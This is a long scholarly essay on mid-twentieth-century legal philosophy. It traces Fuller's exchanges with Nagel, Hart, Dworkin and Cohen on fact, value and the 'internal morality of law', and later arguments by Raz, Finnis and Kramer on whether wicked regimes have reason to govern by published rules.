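Fuller himself raised the obvious objection that knowing some ways of opening clams are better than others doesn't tell us whether opening clams is a good thing to do. He answered that people rarely act on a single purpose. Suppose the boy goes to an aquarium to watch clams feeding and digging in the sand. He may have dropped his original purpose, or he may have wanted to learn about clams all along and found a better way to do it. To understand the change, Fuller thought, we have to share in the evaluation that led the boy to make it. We had judged the sponge by whether it served the end of opening the clam, and now we have to judge that end too.

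But we are still judging it as a means, this time of satisfying the boy's curiosity. The poisoner's purposes are connected in the same way. If he stops grinding powders and makes friends with his brother's doctor, we may wonder whether he has relented or has found a better way to harm his brother. To reach a moral judgment this way, we would have to trace a person's purposes to a final end and show that the end was good. According to Witherspoon, Fuller conceded that we cannot discover the final human end by analysis and observation.

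Nagel (1958), in *On the Fusion of Fact and Value*, replied that the example depends on the distinction Fuller wanted to remove. To call one of the boy's actions bad, we must be able to say which action we mean, and that requires describing a fact. A doctor who prescribes penicillin for pneumonia has no basis for judging that it will do the patient good unless he knows the patient's condition and the drug's effects. Nagel also thought Fuller had established "at best a tautology". Studying purposive behaviour means asking how well actions serve a goal, so it necessarily involves judging how well they serve it. Those judgments give an action value only in relation to that goal.

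### A missed target and a failed tango

In *A Rejoinder to Professor Nagel* (1958), Fuller reduced the dispute to two questions. Can we always give an adequate non-evaluative account of the thing we are evaluating? And do we need such an account before we are entitled to evaluate it? He took Nagel to say yes to both, and disagreed.

Fuller pointed out that we can say a marksman's bullet missed the target without being able to trace its trajectory. We can also say of a dancer, "He is trying to tango, but is not succeeding", when we could not begin to describe what he is doing. Fuller then imagined a lawsuit about dancing. A night club hires a couple who have promised that they can do all the standard ballroom steps. The band plays a tango on their first night, the club dismisses them for being unable to dance it, and they sue. The judge has to choose between making the customers describe the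 couple's movements, so that the jury decides whether they were a tango, and letting the customers testify, "Whatever they were doing, it was not a tango."

American courts had tried something like the stricter course. Under their Opinion Rule, an ordinary witness could not say that a car that skidded on ice had been going "too fast", but instead had to estimate its speed in miles per hour. Fuller believed that every careful student of the law of evidence had condemned the rule. A witness can honestly be more certain that the car was going too fast than of any particular speed.

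Fuller's doubts about non-evaluative accounts went further. He wrote that if we were shown a dubious assembly of mechanical parts, the questions "Is it a steam engine?" and "Is it a good steam engine?" would overlap. One critic suggested defining a steam engine by its parts and their arrangement. Fuller predicted that any such definition would contain ambiguities, which we would have to resolve by asking which machine could do a steam engine's work.

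Fuller made the same claim about legal orders. He imagined a government whose officials ignore the rules they claim to enforce, another that keeps all its laws secret, and a third that passes only retrospective laws. He thought nobody would say that any of them had a legal order. But every real government has some of these faults. Fuller therefore argued that the existence of a legal order is a matter of degree, and that we can determine it only by measuring a society against an ideal.

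Fuller also had a good answer to the charge of tautology. He said he had chosen the boy because at first we don't know what the boy is trying to do. We work out the goal partly by noticing what his movements would be good for, and someone who knew nothing about clams might never guess it. A judgment about suitable means therefore helps us discover a fact about what the boy is doing. This is a substantive claim about how people understand one another, and it does not follow from the meaning of "purposive".

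### Pulleys, swallows and kidneys

Nagel (1959), in *Fact, Value, and Human Purpose*, began with the word "adequate", which Fuller had not explained. Nagel argued that an account is adequate only for some purpose. A physicist calculating the mechanical advantage of a set of pulleys can ignore their price and the strength of the cord, but a builder who wants to lift bricks with them cannot. Neither needs a complete description. The marksman is therefore no difficulty for Nagel, because "There is no hole in the target" describes the target without evaluating anything, and that is enough to tell us that the bullet missed.

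Fuller had also claimed that knowing the boy's purpose would let us describe even his physical movements more accurately. Nagel denied that this followed. If we were recording the direction and extent of the movements to see whether the boy had recovered from a crippling illness, describing how well he was opening the clam need not make the record more accurate. Fuller may be right that people notice more when they know what someone is trying to do, but a film camera would record the movements without anyone needing to know their purpose.

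Nagel's next complaint was that Fuller used "evaluation" for different activities. Usually he meant judging how well something serves as a means, as we do when we decide that the sponge is useless. But the night club's customers are using incomplete evidence to classify what they saw. We do the same when we call a tree an oak after looking at its leaves and bark, or recognise a barn swallow that we could not describe in detail. Nagel was willing to call weighing such evidence "evaluation", but it doesn't involve judging a means.

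This answer works better for the customers than for Fuller's original dancer. "It was not a tango" would also be true of a couple who were waltzing beautifully. To say that a man is trying to tango and failing, we have to attribute an aim to him and judge his dancing by it. But we needn't think the tango is worth dancing. As Nagel had pointed out earlier, actions have value relative to specified ends, so we can judge a means without endorsing its end.

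Nagel compared legal orders to kidneys. Anatomists can identify a kidney by its structure. They have also discovered that kidneys normally keep the blood in a certain chemical state, and we may decide to make this part of the definition, so that an organ that fails to do it doesn't count as a kidney. "Kidney" is then what Nagel calls a functional term. We have to judge how well an organ performs before we can call it a kidney, but only because our definition requires it. Similarly, if Fuller defines a legal order by an ideal, it is trivial that we have to evaluate a society to decide whether it has a legal order.

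Nagel seems to have misread the ideal, however. He took Fuller to mean that a legal order must meet minimal moral standards and help to achieve moral ends. But Fuller wrote that his three imaginary governments fell far short even of "an order devoted to evil ends", because nobody could follow their laws or rely on them. A cruel government might publish its laws in advance and keep to them for reasons of its own. We can therefore ask how far a society meets this standard without asking what its laws are for. Fuller later held that meeting the standard was itself a moral achievement, but that claim needs a separate argument.

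In his last reply, Nagel argued that nobody can evaluate a thing responsibly unless he can also identify it, however roughly, in non-evaluative terms. The builder who thinks a pulley is the best machine for his jobs can also say that its cord is 200 feet long. Nagel admitted that people often describe and evaluate at once without noticing, but they have to separate the two when somebody challenges them. For example, if the dancers dispute what the customers said about them, somebody will eventually have to describe how the dancers moved their feet.

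This seems right about the dancers, but Fuller had a harder example, which he had put to Nagel at the 1956 meeting without getting an answer. Lawyers may agree that a sentence is a poor formulation of some common-law rule, even though no two statements of the rule use quite the same words. Fuller asked what the sentence was a poor formulation of. Nagel's 1959 article doesn't discuss the example. Nagel could have replied that anyone can list the decisions from which lawyers derive the rule, but the list would not be enough, because lawyers also choose between formulations by asking what those decisions were meant to achieve.

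### Whose end, and which one

Neither man persuaded the other. Fuller (1965) answered critics of his later work in *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, where he referred them to the exchange with Nagel and cited the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Charles Taylor in support.

Suppose Fuller was right about the boy, and we cannot describe purposive conduct without using some standard of success. The same is true of the poisoner. An observer watching him collect berries and weigh powders might be baffled until she realised that he meant to kill his brother. She would then expect him to reject a bitter powder, because the brother would spit it out. "This is bad, it will not last" fits the powder as well as the sponge, with "bad" here meaning useless for killing someone. Hart's observation that not every "ought" is moral also applies to "good" and "bad". If fact and value merge in these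 descriptions, the standard still comes from the agent's end, and we need a further argument to show that it is a moral one.

Fuller's examples from accident law come closer to supplying one. He said "negligence" was plainly a term of evaluation, and it does imply that a person should have taken more care. But a bank robber who escapes the police by driving very fast over ice may have driven superbly for his purpose and still have been negligent, because the law expects him to consider other people on the road whether he cares about them or not. The moral content of "negligence" comes from that duty, and we could not derive it from the fact that he was driving for a purpose.

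Fuller's thesis holds only in part, in that an observer must attribute some end to an agent before judging the agent's competence. The evidence may fit more than one end. A wet sponge is a bad tool for opening a clam but quite a good one for cleaning it, so the boy using the sponge may be opening the clam badly or cleaning it well. We can sometimes find out which by waiting, since a boy who only wants the clam clean will stop when the dirt is gone.

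An agent may also arrange the evidence to mislead us. If the poisoner carries a cup up to his sick brother every evening, a visitor will probably take him for a devoted nurse, and when the brother gets worse, for an unlucky or incompetent one. The visitor may know what good nursing is, but he has attributed the wrong end to the man, perhaps because it is the one a decent person would have. His moral expectations have distorted his judgment of the man's skill, but his mistake is about a fact. Anyone who finds the poisoner's diary can correct it without changing their moral views.

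An end is harder to attribute when the agents have not fully worked it out themselves. Fuller believed that judges often discover what they were trying to do as new cases arise, a process he called "the collaborative articulation of shared purposes". He illustrated it with a series of imaginary lawsuits about a horse. In the first, a thief sells the horse to an innocent buyer, and the court returns it to the owner to avoid creating a market for stolen goods. In a later case, a swindler buys the horse with a forged note, and the owner gets it back from him. But when the swindler has already sold the horse to an innocent buyer, the buyer keeps it, because trade would suffer if buyers had to investigate every earlier sale. In the next case, the innocent buyer resells the horse to a man who knows about the fraud. That man keeps it too, since otherwise the original owner could make the horse unsaleable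 by publicising the fraud.

Fuller left his readers to decide a final case, in which the man who knew about the fraud had also forged the note. He thought judges deciding such cases could come to "see more truly what they were all trying to do from the beginning", even if they lived fifty years apart and in different countries. Nagel agreed that discussion often clarifies a common purpose, but he saw no reason to think the first court shared the aims of the last. He also doubted that the United States Supreme Court had the same purpose when it accepted "separate but equal" treatment of the races in 1896 as when it rejected it in 1954. He considered it a myth that people could have been aiming all along at a result nobody had ever intended or considered.

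Nagel's objection matters for judging competence, though he did not apply it to that. If we could infer an agent's end from whatever happened, no one could ever be said to fail. The neighbour who bought the wrong substance would turn out to have wanted his brother to recover. We need evidence of the end besides the outcome, and in the horse cases we have the reasons the judges gave. Those reasons fit at least two purposes. If the courts wanted to protect innocent buyers, they could take the horse from the forger, since an innocent owner loses little when the forger is the only possible buyer who couldn't keep it. If they wanted titles to stay secure once an innocent person had bought the horse, they might have to let the forger keep it. Until we know which purpose they had, we can't say whether a decision in the forger's favour would carry out their policy well or badly.

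## The debate over The Morality of Law, 1964 to 1969

Fuller thought that lawmaking as a whole has a purpose anyone can recognise, although it may be hard to say what a court was trying to achieve in a particular lawsuit. In *The Morality of Law* (1964, enlarged in 1969), he defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". He argued that anyone who takes up this enterprise has to meet eight requirements, the principles of legality, which he called the internal morality of law. Hart reviewed the book in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965 and objected that by the same reasoning there would be a morality of poisoning.

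### The failures of King Rex

Fuller introduces the requirements through a story about a new king called Rex, who is eager to reform his country's law. Rex repeals the old law and starts to write a code, but finds that he is bad at making general rules, so he decides each dispute as it comes. His subjects can find no pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code and keeps it secret. Next he proposes to settle each year's disputes at the start of the following year, with the benefit of hindsight, and his subjects explain that they need to know the rules before they act.

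The code that Rex finally publishes is so obscure that even lawyers cannot understand it. When experts clarify the wording, it becomes obvious that the provisions contradict one another. The next version is consistent but demands the impossible. Subjects now have ten seconds, instead of ten days, to appear when the king summons them. Rex removes these demands, but by then he is amending the code so often that nobody can keep up with it. When the text finally stops changing, Rex, who is also the judge, hands down judgments that have nothing to do with it.

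*Natural Law as Professional Ethics* (Luban, 2000) lists the eight requirements that Rex violates in turn. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradictions, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should apply them as announced. As in his exchange with Nagel, Fuller held that a total failure in any one produces "something that is not properly called a legal system at all".

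Rex is a conscientious reformer throughout, and he fails because he is bad at making law. The story therefore separates the principles of legality from the aims that a law serves, as Fuller intended. But it also makes the principles look like rules of technique, so Fuller needed a further reason to call them moral.

One of Fuller's reasons was that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that is secret, unintelligible, or made only after they acted. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, treats this as his chief argument. The argument shows that Rex's subjects have no moral obligation to obey his rules, but it doesn't yet show that Rex has acted immorally. Similarly, if a host forgets to put the address on an invitation, the guests have no duty to turn up, but the host may only have been absent-minded.

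Fuller also distinguished a morality of duty, which covers "the most obvious demands of social living", from a morality of aspiration, which concerns human excellence. A government can have a duty to publish its laws, but it can only aspire to make them perfectly clear. A legislator who falls short of perfect clarity has a failing but may have done no wrong. Luban points out that not all such failings are moral. He would like to play the piano and can't, but nobody criticizes him for it. Fuller therefore had to explain why a lawmaker's shortcomings are more like dishonesty or neglect than like poor piano playing.

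Fuller contrasted the internal morality of law with its external morality, meaning the justice of the laws' aims. In his 1965 reply, he wrote that a public prosecutor cannot bring a charge whenever somebody complains, so the prosecutor's choices partly rewrite the criminal code. The prosecutor is considering internal morality when he asks whether he has drifted away from the statutes through carelessness, and external morality when he asks whether a just legislator would openly enact the pattern of his prosecutions.

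### "The morality of poisoning"

Cliteur (1999), in *Fuller's Faith*, quotes the central passage of Hart's review. "Poisoning is no doubt a purposive activity", Hart wrote, and reflection on its purpose may show that it has "internal principles", such as avoiding any poison, however lethal, that makes the victim vomit. But calling these principles "the morality of poisoning" would, he argued, blur the distinction between "the notion of efficiency for a purpose" and the "final judgments about activities and purposes" that belong to morality. Hart was willing to speak of principles of legality, but he regarded them as principles of good craftsmanship.

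In 1958 Hart's example was a poisoner criticising one of his own failed attempts. By 1965 Hart had extended it to something like a set of rules for poisoning, of the kind every other trade has. According to Cliteur, most commentators sided with Hart and thought up variants of the example. The philosopher Martin Golding observed that safecracking has standards of excellence, but that it would be strange to call them an internal morality. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, was "struck by how little was at stake" when he reread the whole debate.

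The dispute is about more than a word, however, because it affects the assessment question. If the internal principles of every purposive activity were moral principles, nobody could judge competence without making a moral judgment, and even saying that a poisoner had chosen a good poison would be slight moral praise. Hart was right to reject this. But it doesn't follow that the principles of legality, like the poisoner's, are not moral, since some activities may have internal principles that are moral for reasons specific to those activities.

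Cliteur suggests such a reason. He says we can speak of a morality of a good activity, such as loving, but only of effectiveness in an evil one, such as torture. On his view law is always better than lawlessness, so its principles count as a morality. But then we have to judge the activity before we know whether its principles are moral, which is close to Hart's point.

Cliteur also borrows a question from the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who asked what the principles of legality are supposed to be efficient for. A regime that wants to crush opposition may do better with secret orders and unpredictable officials, a point that later writers on tyranny took up at length. So the principles are not simply advice on how to control people. But Hart could answer that the poisoner's principles aren't simply advice on how to kill people either, since a murderer who uses an axe doesn't need to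 worry about whether the victim will vomit.

Hart's own position was less settled than his comparison with poisoning suggests. Waldron (2008) argues in *Positivism and Legality* that Hart never gave Fuller a clear response, and that he sometimes suggested that legality has moral significance and elsewhere scorned the idea. In 1958 Hart had found a part of justice in the even application of general rules, but there is no similar connection between justice and the choice of a tasteless poison.

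Ronald Dworkin, then a law professor at Yale, objected on different grounds in *Philosophy Morality and Law* (1965), a long review of the book, and again in *The Elusive Morality of Law* (1965), a shorter version for a symposium that April. He agreed that it is wrong to hound a man to death with a retroactive criminal statute, but thought it wrong only because it is a wrongful killing. As Fuller paraphrased him, the act would be no better and no worse if the killer had used an axe. Dworkin also imagined a legislature that overlooks an inconsistency so serious that its new statute has no effect. "Where is the immorality", he asked. Together the two examples suggest that an internal morality of law adds little, because ordinary morality already condemns any harm that a breach of legality causes, and there seems to be nothing to condemn in a breach that harms nobody.

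The philosopher Marshall Cohen spoke at the same symposium and published his criticism as *Law, Morality and Purpose* (1965). According to Fuller, Cohen agreed with Hart that the idea of an internal morality confuses morality with efficiency. He and Dworkin also held that "moral standards are never enacted". Cohen also charged that everything Fuller had written had the single aim of discrediting positivism and upholding natural law. Even if true, this charge has no bearing on whether a lawmaker's principles resemble a poisoner's. Fuller called it a criticism of his "whole life as a scholar" and declined to answer it there.

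### Cheating on the rules

Fuller began his reply with a large concession, that the principles of legality could be regarded simply as means to a certain kind of order. He added two qualifications. The first was that this order meant control through general rules that people can use to direct their own behaviour, not control over people generally. The second was that once such a system exists, it has a moral force in people's lives that those in power can abuse. Most citizens dislike breaking the law and usually have a moral duty to obey it. An official can exploit this by demanding obedience in the name of the rules while he does as he pleases. Fuller concluded that the citizen's duty to obey gives the lawmaker a matching responsibility not to undermine it.

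His best example comes from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had studied an American federal agency where a washroom notice, signed by the district commissioner, forbade anyone to use more than one paper towel. Everybody ignored it, including senior officials. Then an agent who had quarrelled with his superiors took a second towel in front of an administrator, and received a reprimand for disobeying the order. Blau observed that such a rule gives superiors more power, because it lets them punish people whenever they see fit. He added that a city government can use a neglected ordinance against noise to disrupt an opposition candidate's campaign.

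The example supports Fuller's case more strongly than he pointed out. If the principles of legality were only advice on controlling people efficiently, the agency's officials would have made no mistake, since ignoring the notice for months gave them power over everyone in the building. But they still treated the agent unfairly, and because their scheme worked, that unfairness can't be a kind of inefficiency.

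A poisoner may depend on trust too. The sick man drinks what his brother brings him because he thinks that his brother is nursing him. But the principles of poisoning tell the brother how to keep up this false trust, whereas the principles of legality tell a ruler how to deserve the trust that his subjects place in the rules. If the poisoner ignores his principles, his victim may well survive, and nobody will complain that the poisoner has let him down. If an official ignores the published rules and punishes someone who kept to them, that person has a complaint against him, even if the punishment is trivial. (Under a cruel statute a policeman who fails to enforce it may be doing people a kindness, so the complaint is not available every time officials and rules part company.)

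Hart had reserved the word "morality" for final judgments about activities and purposes. Fuller disagreed, because he thought a person could act morally without being in a position to pass a final judgment on everything the act would lead to. This seems right. A clerk who counts votes honestly acts well even if he has no idea which candidate would govern better, and he would still be cheating if he miscounted to help the better one.

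Fuller answered Dworkin's axe example by arguing that a general principle can take a special form in a special setting. Breaking promises is wrong everywhere, but whether a politician has made a promise, a prediction or an assurance of good intentions depends on how people talk in politics. Similarly, legal morality deals with abuses that only lawmakers and officials can commit. Fuller wrote that it restrains them not "from murdering people, but from undermining the integrity of the law itself".

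Dworkin could accept this and still say that the underlying principle is ordinary honesty. But his comparison omits that someone who kills with a retroactive statute, unlike someone who kills with an axe, pretends that his victim broke a rule and uses a court and a prison to support the pretense. Whether we call this a breach of a special legal morality or just a fraud, it is a moral wrong in addition to the killing, and so it differs from bad craftsmanship.

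Dworkin's other example is harder for Fuller. Fuller replied that he would like to see a statute so contradictory that a citizen could safely ignore it, because the courts had always rescued such statutes in ways he could never have predicted. That is a reasonable warning to the citizen, but a legislator who overlooks a contradiction has not cheated anyone. Fuller answers that people can also undermine the law through "sloth and indifference", and he illustrates this from *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Parents punish a child more severely for breaking a plate while helping with the dishes than for a small act of deliberate destruction, and they give contradictory orders, especially on Sunday evenings after a day out. Although they aren't trying to deceive the child, we can still blame them for insisting on obedience while taking so little care over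 their orders.

This extends the internal morality of law to cover neglect as well as abuse, but no further. Rex works hard, listens to complaints and repeatedly revises his code. If he simply lacks talent, his drafting failures are failures of craftsmanship, as Hart said, and it would be unkind to call them immoral.

Piaget watched Swiss children play marbles by very complicated rules and concluded that they mature morally as they come to see that keeping the rules is an essential part of the game. He had considered an objection much like Hart's, that a child may keep the rules only because he enjoys the game and cannot have it otherwise. Fuller answered that this might be true if an adult laid down the rules and settled the disputes. He argued that the children instead make the rules, interpret them and play by them all at once, and that their moral sense develops because they depend on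 one another.

The answer works for marbles and for a society whose citizens have some say in its laws, but it works badly for a tyranny, which is the case that matters most here. A tyrant is in the position of the adult who lays down the rules and decides whether the marble left the circle. By Fuller's account, the tyrant's subjects might then keep the rules only to be left alone, and the tyrant might keep them only because doing so suits him.

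### Fists, elbows and a well-behaved monarch

Fuller told his readers that they could accept an internal morality of law without sharing his belief that respect for it inclines a lawmaker towards just laws. With that belief he answered the tendency question and restated the affinity claim of 1958. As Dworkin had understood Fuller's argument for the belief, a tyrant who has to publish his laws will fear the publicity. Fuller complained that this made the tyrant "a most remarkable fellow" who wanted to put his iniquities into a statute and then hide it from everyone.

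Fuller had argued in *The Morality of Law* that when rulers act by known rules, the public can judge whether the rules are fair. He added that even a man who answers only to his own conscience will answer more responsibly if he has to put his principles into words. Repeating an old saying, he wrote that people do most of the world's injustice with their elbows, not their fists. We use our fists for a definite purpose and know that we must answer for it, but we suppose that our elbows move at random, even though our neighbour may be painfully aware that we are steadily pushing him off his seat.

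Fuller's account of careless injustice is believable. An official who has to write down his rule for granting licences may discover that he has been refusing one kind of applicant for years, and he may be ashamed. The account offers much less against deliberate injustice. A man who hates his brother knows what he is doing, and a government that sets out to persecute a minority has usually put its principle into words already.

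Fuller distinguished logical consistency from what he called "motivational affinity" to explain what sort of connection he was claiming. His example was a primary school teacher who loves to teach and likes bright and dull pupils equally well, but does not like to teach disabled ones. This attitude is puzzling but not contradictory, because we would expect such a teacher to take special pleasure in helping a disabled child to learn. Fuller said that he had likewise never claimed that evil aims and respect for legality contradict each other. He had granted in the book that one could conceive, "by stretching the imagination", of an evil monarch with the most iniquitous ends and a genuine respect for the principles of legality.

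Fuller therefore agreed with Hart that a ruler can combine skill in lawmaking with evil ends. His example of the teacher also shows that the affinity depends on motive. The teacher is puzzling because we assume that he loves teaching for his pupils' sake. If we learn that he mainly enjoys hearing a class recite in unison, we are no longer surprised that he prefers to leave some children out. Similarly, a law-abiding tyrant's cruelty is strange if he follows the law so that his subjects can plan their own lives, but not if he follows it because predictable punishment makes people obey. Fuller's phrase "genuine respect" suggests the better motive and so makes the monarch sound more improbable than he need be.

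Fuller said that if he were writing a horror story about the law, he would make this monarch the villain. Crafty evil is more interesting than clumsy destructiveness, which is why Arthur Conan Doyle made Professor Moriarty almost as clever as Sherlock Holmes. But real evil, he said, is mostly dull. He cited Hannah Arendt's book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Its subtitle is *A Report on the Banality of Evil*.

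Eichmann gives Fuller little support, because Fuller needed examples of evildoers whose projects were muddled. Arendt called Eichmann's evil banal because she found him shallow and thoughtless, but he could be both and still run an orderly project, keeping up his files and running his trains on schedule. His dullness helped him to carry it out without asking what it was for. The contrast with Moriarty shows that great wrongdoers need not be brilliant, but it does not show that order and coherence draw people towards the good.

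### Five supports for the affinity claim

Fuller then gave five arguments, and ended by declaring that "order, coherence, and clarity have an affinity with goodness and moral behavior". He left out the comparison with evil that he had made in 1958, although he had quoted it a few pages earlier. The claim is much easier to defend without the comparison, but it could be true even if order, coherence, and clarity had just as much affinity with evil, in which case they would give no reason to expect goodness.

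He started with life, which depends on an ordered arrangement of matter. He wrote that "entropy is death" and argued that since morality exists at least to protect life, it must protect order. But a poisoner's body is as well ordered as his victim's, and he needs it to be. The order of living tissue also differs from the order of a person's aims or a country's laws, since a prison camp can be extremely orderly and kill most of the people in it.

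Fuller next argues that human beings, unlike most animals, can extend their abilities by making rules for themselves. Language is the most widespread example, and neither morals nor law could exist without this capacity. He is right that goodness requires it, but so does well-organised evil, since fraud needs a language to lie in and a gang like that of Plato's thieves needs rules.

The third argument returns to Piaget, who found that children's moral and intellectual abilities develop along parallel lines and at about the same time. Both require a child to stand back from a situation and put aside the feelings of the moment. This is the only one of the five arguments that rests on systematic observation, and it deserves some weight. A child who cannot detach himself from his own wishes will find it hard to be fair, but detachment can also help a poisoner carry out his plan. Children also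 develop in many unrelated ways as they grow, so the two abilities could improve together simply because both improve with age. To support the affinity claim, one would have to show that among people of the same age, those who reason better also behave better.

Fuller's fourth argument is the most promising because it describes how goodness might spread from procedure to aims. Language, law, custom and the rules of games all work best, he says, when people respect one another. To communicate successfully, we have to adapt to how other people use words. Similarly, a lawmaker should not condemn people for breaking rules they could not have known, or punish them for what happened without their fault or intent. A conscientious system of law therefore has some respect for human dignity built into it, and Fuller thinks it "reasonable to suppose" that this respect will tend to carry over into the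 laws' aims.

The argument uses "respect" in more than one sense. A confidence trickster carefully adapts his mind to how his victim talks and what the victim expects, but he does so to rob him. Communication requires attention to other people, which need not involve concern for them. Fuller's argument is stronger for the conscientious lawmaker, who does treat his subjects as people able to understand a rule and choose to follow it. Whether this lawmaker will then want to treat them well in other respects is a question of fact, and Fuller only supposes that he will. A habit of fairness could easily spread in this way, but a judge could also limit it to working hours, or to people he recognises as fellow citizens.

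Luban states a version in which the influence runs the other way, so that evil aims undermine legality. Laws that assault human dignity tend to damage the moral relationship between rulers and ruled, on which the rule of law depends. This fits Fuller's remark in 1958 that respect for legal form decayed most in the most odious branches of Nazi law. If this is right, a wicked regime will have difficulty staying lawful towards its victims. But the regime can resolve the conflict by giving up either legality or its aims, so Luban's version gives little reason to expect that careful lawmaking will make wicked rulers better.

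The last argument is an analogy with psychoanalysis. Fuller believed that psychoanalysis was the only treatment for psychological and "moral" ills in which healer and patient really interact. He said that a doctor who gives shock treatment acts on the patient, while an analyst acts with him, under a contract that both must keep. (Anna Freud thought the usual technique was unsuitable for young children because they could not keep such a contract.) The patient gains a clearer and more coherent idea of himself, and the hope is that this will help him escape from "dark and destructive impulses".

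This is the weakest of the five. The claim that no other treatment involved real interaction was doubtful even in 1965, since the American psychologist Carl Rogers had by then been practising and teaching his own talking therapy for years. More importantly, Fuller reports a hope and gives no results. The patients also chose to come, presumably because they already wanted to be rid of their destructive impulses. A poisoner who fully understood his hatred might keep it and only stop feeling guilty about it.

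### Law and management

The 1969 revised edition ends with a new chapter, "A Reply to Critics", in which Fuller mostly developed the argument about trust. Luban quotes him as saying that legal morality is a role morality, with "special standards applicable to the discharge of a distinctive social function", much like lawyers' ethics. Fuller also complained that no modern positivist gave a central place to the limits contained in "the law job" itself.

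Luban thinks this explains why the two sides so often misunderstood each other. By "the morality of law" Fuller meant the morality of making laws, but his critics thought he meant the moral content of the resulting laws. When positivists denied that law must have any moral content, Fuller thought they were denying that any moral code governs the lawmaker. He found that claim preposterous, but they had not meant it. Luban compares Fuller's lawmaker to a lawyer who drafts a contract for other people and must bear in mind that they will have to live under it.

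The chapter also distinguishes law from managerial direction. A manager gives orders so that his subordinates will carry out his purposes. The orders need to be known, clear, consistent, possible to follow and fairly stable, so most of the eight principles are useful to him as technique. But if he tells a clerk to ignore yesterday's instruction, he has usually broken no promise, because the instruction was for the manager's own benefit. Law, as Fuller saw it, gives citizens a framework within which to pursue their own purposes. A government that publishes a rule thereby assures citizens that it will judge them by that rule, and it breaks its word if it judges them by another.

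This concedes a good deal to Hart. Clarity and consistency are good craftsmanship in an order to clean the warehouse, but they have no moral significance until somebody relies on the order in running his own life. The main moral requirement is that officials keep to the rules they have announced, and the other principles matter morally because of their role in that commitment. Hart's poisoner has made no comparable commitment to his victim about how he will choose his poisons. Fuller's argument about trust therefore answers the poisoning objection, at least for rulers who ask people to live by their rules.

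The affinity claim does not answer the objection. Suppose a ruler announces, in plain words and a year in advance, that the members of a religious minority must leave the country by a certain date or go to prison. He never amends the decree, and his police arrest nobody before midnight on the last day. Arresting people a week early would have wronged them further, and Fuller can explain why. But none of his five supports gives much reason to expect that a ruler who keeps to his announced date will come to doubt the decree. An observer can say that the ruler planned the expulsion competently and kept his word about the date, and still condemn the expulsion.

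## Whether a wicked regime has reason to govern by law: the argument since 1977

A ruler who gives a year's notice of a decree, and waits until the midnight deadline to make his arrests, gives the people he wants to be rid of time to hide their money or organise protests. He could have taken them by surprise. From 1977 onwards, legal philosophers argued about whether a wicked ruler has any good reason to wait. If keeping to published rules serves wicked aims as well as decent ones, he has the same reason as any other government. But if it hinders wicked aims in particular, wicked rulers will tend to give it up, and a government's respect for law will be some evidence of its aims.

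### A sharp knife

In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), Joseph Raz, an Oxford philosopher and former student of Hart, argued that law serves good and wicked regimes equally. By the rule of law he meant something close to Fuller's principles of legality, together with independent and accessible courts. He argued that law has to guide people's behaviour, which it can't do unless they can find out what it requires. Keeping to the principles therefore makes law good at its job, as sharpness makes a knife good at cutting, and a robber wants a sharp knife as much as a surgeon does. Raz accepted that a state with racial segregation and religious persecution might conform to the rule of law better than any Western democracy. He thought its legal system would be far worse, although it would excel in that one respect.

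Raz holds that we can judge how well a government meets the standards of legality without considering its aims. His comparison also suggests that legality is equally useful to everyone, which is a separate claim. For example, a torch is equally bright whoever holds it, but a burglar has less use for a bright torch than a nightwatchman does.

Raz thought legality had some value apart from the ends it serves. He held that law cannot respect people's dignity unless they can plan their lives around it. But he regarded legality mainly as protection against a danger that law itself creates. Peña Freire (2014), in *Reasons for Legality*, objects that this is like blaming the knife for the robbery. Raz is right about some evils, since nobody can suffer under a retroactive statute where there are no statutes. But rulers can also oppress people without using law, and published rules may protect their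 subjects from that too.

John Finnis rejected the knife comparison in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He thought that Fuller and his critics had never made clear what they meant by asking whether a tyranny "can" govern lawfully. Finnis asked what reason a tyrant could have to do so. He was not interested in whether lawful tyranny was logically possible, and Fuller's suggestion that history contains no examples did not satisfy him. He argued that the point of governing by law is a fair and reciprocal relationship between rulers and ruled, which a tyrant holds in contempt. A selfish tyrant wants wealth or obedience, a fanatical one wants his ideal society, and fixed rules limit the "freedom of manoeuvre" of both. A tyranny therefore has no "self-sufficient reason" to accept the discipline of law.

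A reason can be strong without being self-sufficient, as when a man who hates exercise runs every morning for thirty years because his doctor has frightened him. Finnis allowed that tyrants may keep to the law for tactical reasons, and he warned that conspirators regularly gain and hold power by scrupulously observing constitutional forms for a time. His claim is most convincing when applied to how long lawfulness will last. A tyrant has reason to keep the rules only while they are useful to him, whereas a ruler who values fair dealing for its own sake also has reason to keep them when they aren't. It is less clear that losing room for manoeuvre hampers only the wicked, since Finnis himself thought that a good government must occasionally depart from the constitution, perhaps drastically, to protect what the constitution is for.

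Raz later abandoned the neutral position. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on a law blog, quotes his new conclusion that the rule of law tends to secure that a government acts "with the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed". Honest mistakes about those interests do not violate the rule of law. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal, describes this ideal as government acting as custodian of the interests of the governed. If the rule of law includes that intention by definition, a tyrant can't have it, just as Aristotle's wicked man can't have practical wisdom. That would tell us nothing about how tyrants behave. But "tends to secure" suggests a more interesting claim, which needs evidence, that governing by law makes rulers more likely to serve their subjects. Fuller had believed something similar.

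### Two dictators with the same list

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, defended the neutrality of law in *In Defense of Legal Positivism* (1999) by arguing that wicked rulers have strong selfish reasons to govern by it. In a later article, he summarises the advantages of law for such rulers. They can use it to make their wishes clear to people. It gives people an incentive to comply, because officials tend to punish the disobedient and leave the obedient alone. It also allows officials to coordinate with one another, which they must do to run anything large for long. Kramer limits the claim to rulers who want to control more than "a handful of families" over a sustained period.

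Kramer is concerned with reasons, not actual motives. A consideration counts as a reason for an official if it would move a clear-sighted person with the official's aims, even if no real official has ever noticed it. He therefore thinks research into the motives of real tyrants would be largely irrelevant. He also excludes the advantage of merely looking virtuous. A dictator who holds a fair trial only to impress foreign visitors is relying on their belief that fair trials are morally important, so his behaviour is no evidence that fair trials are morally neutral.

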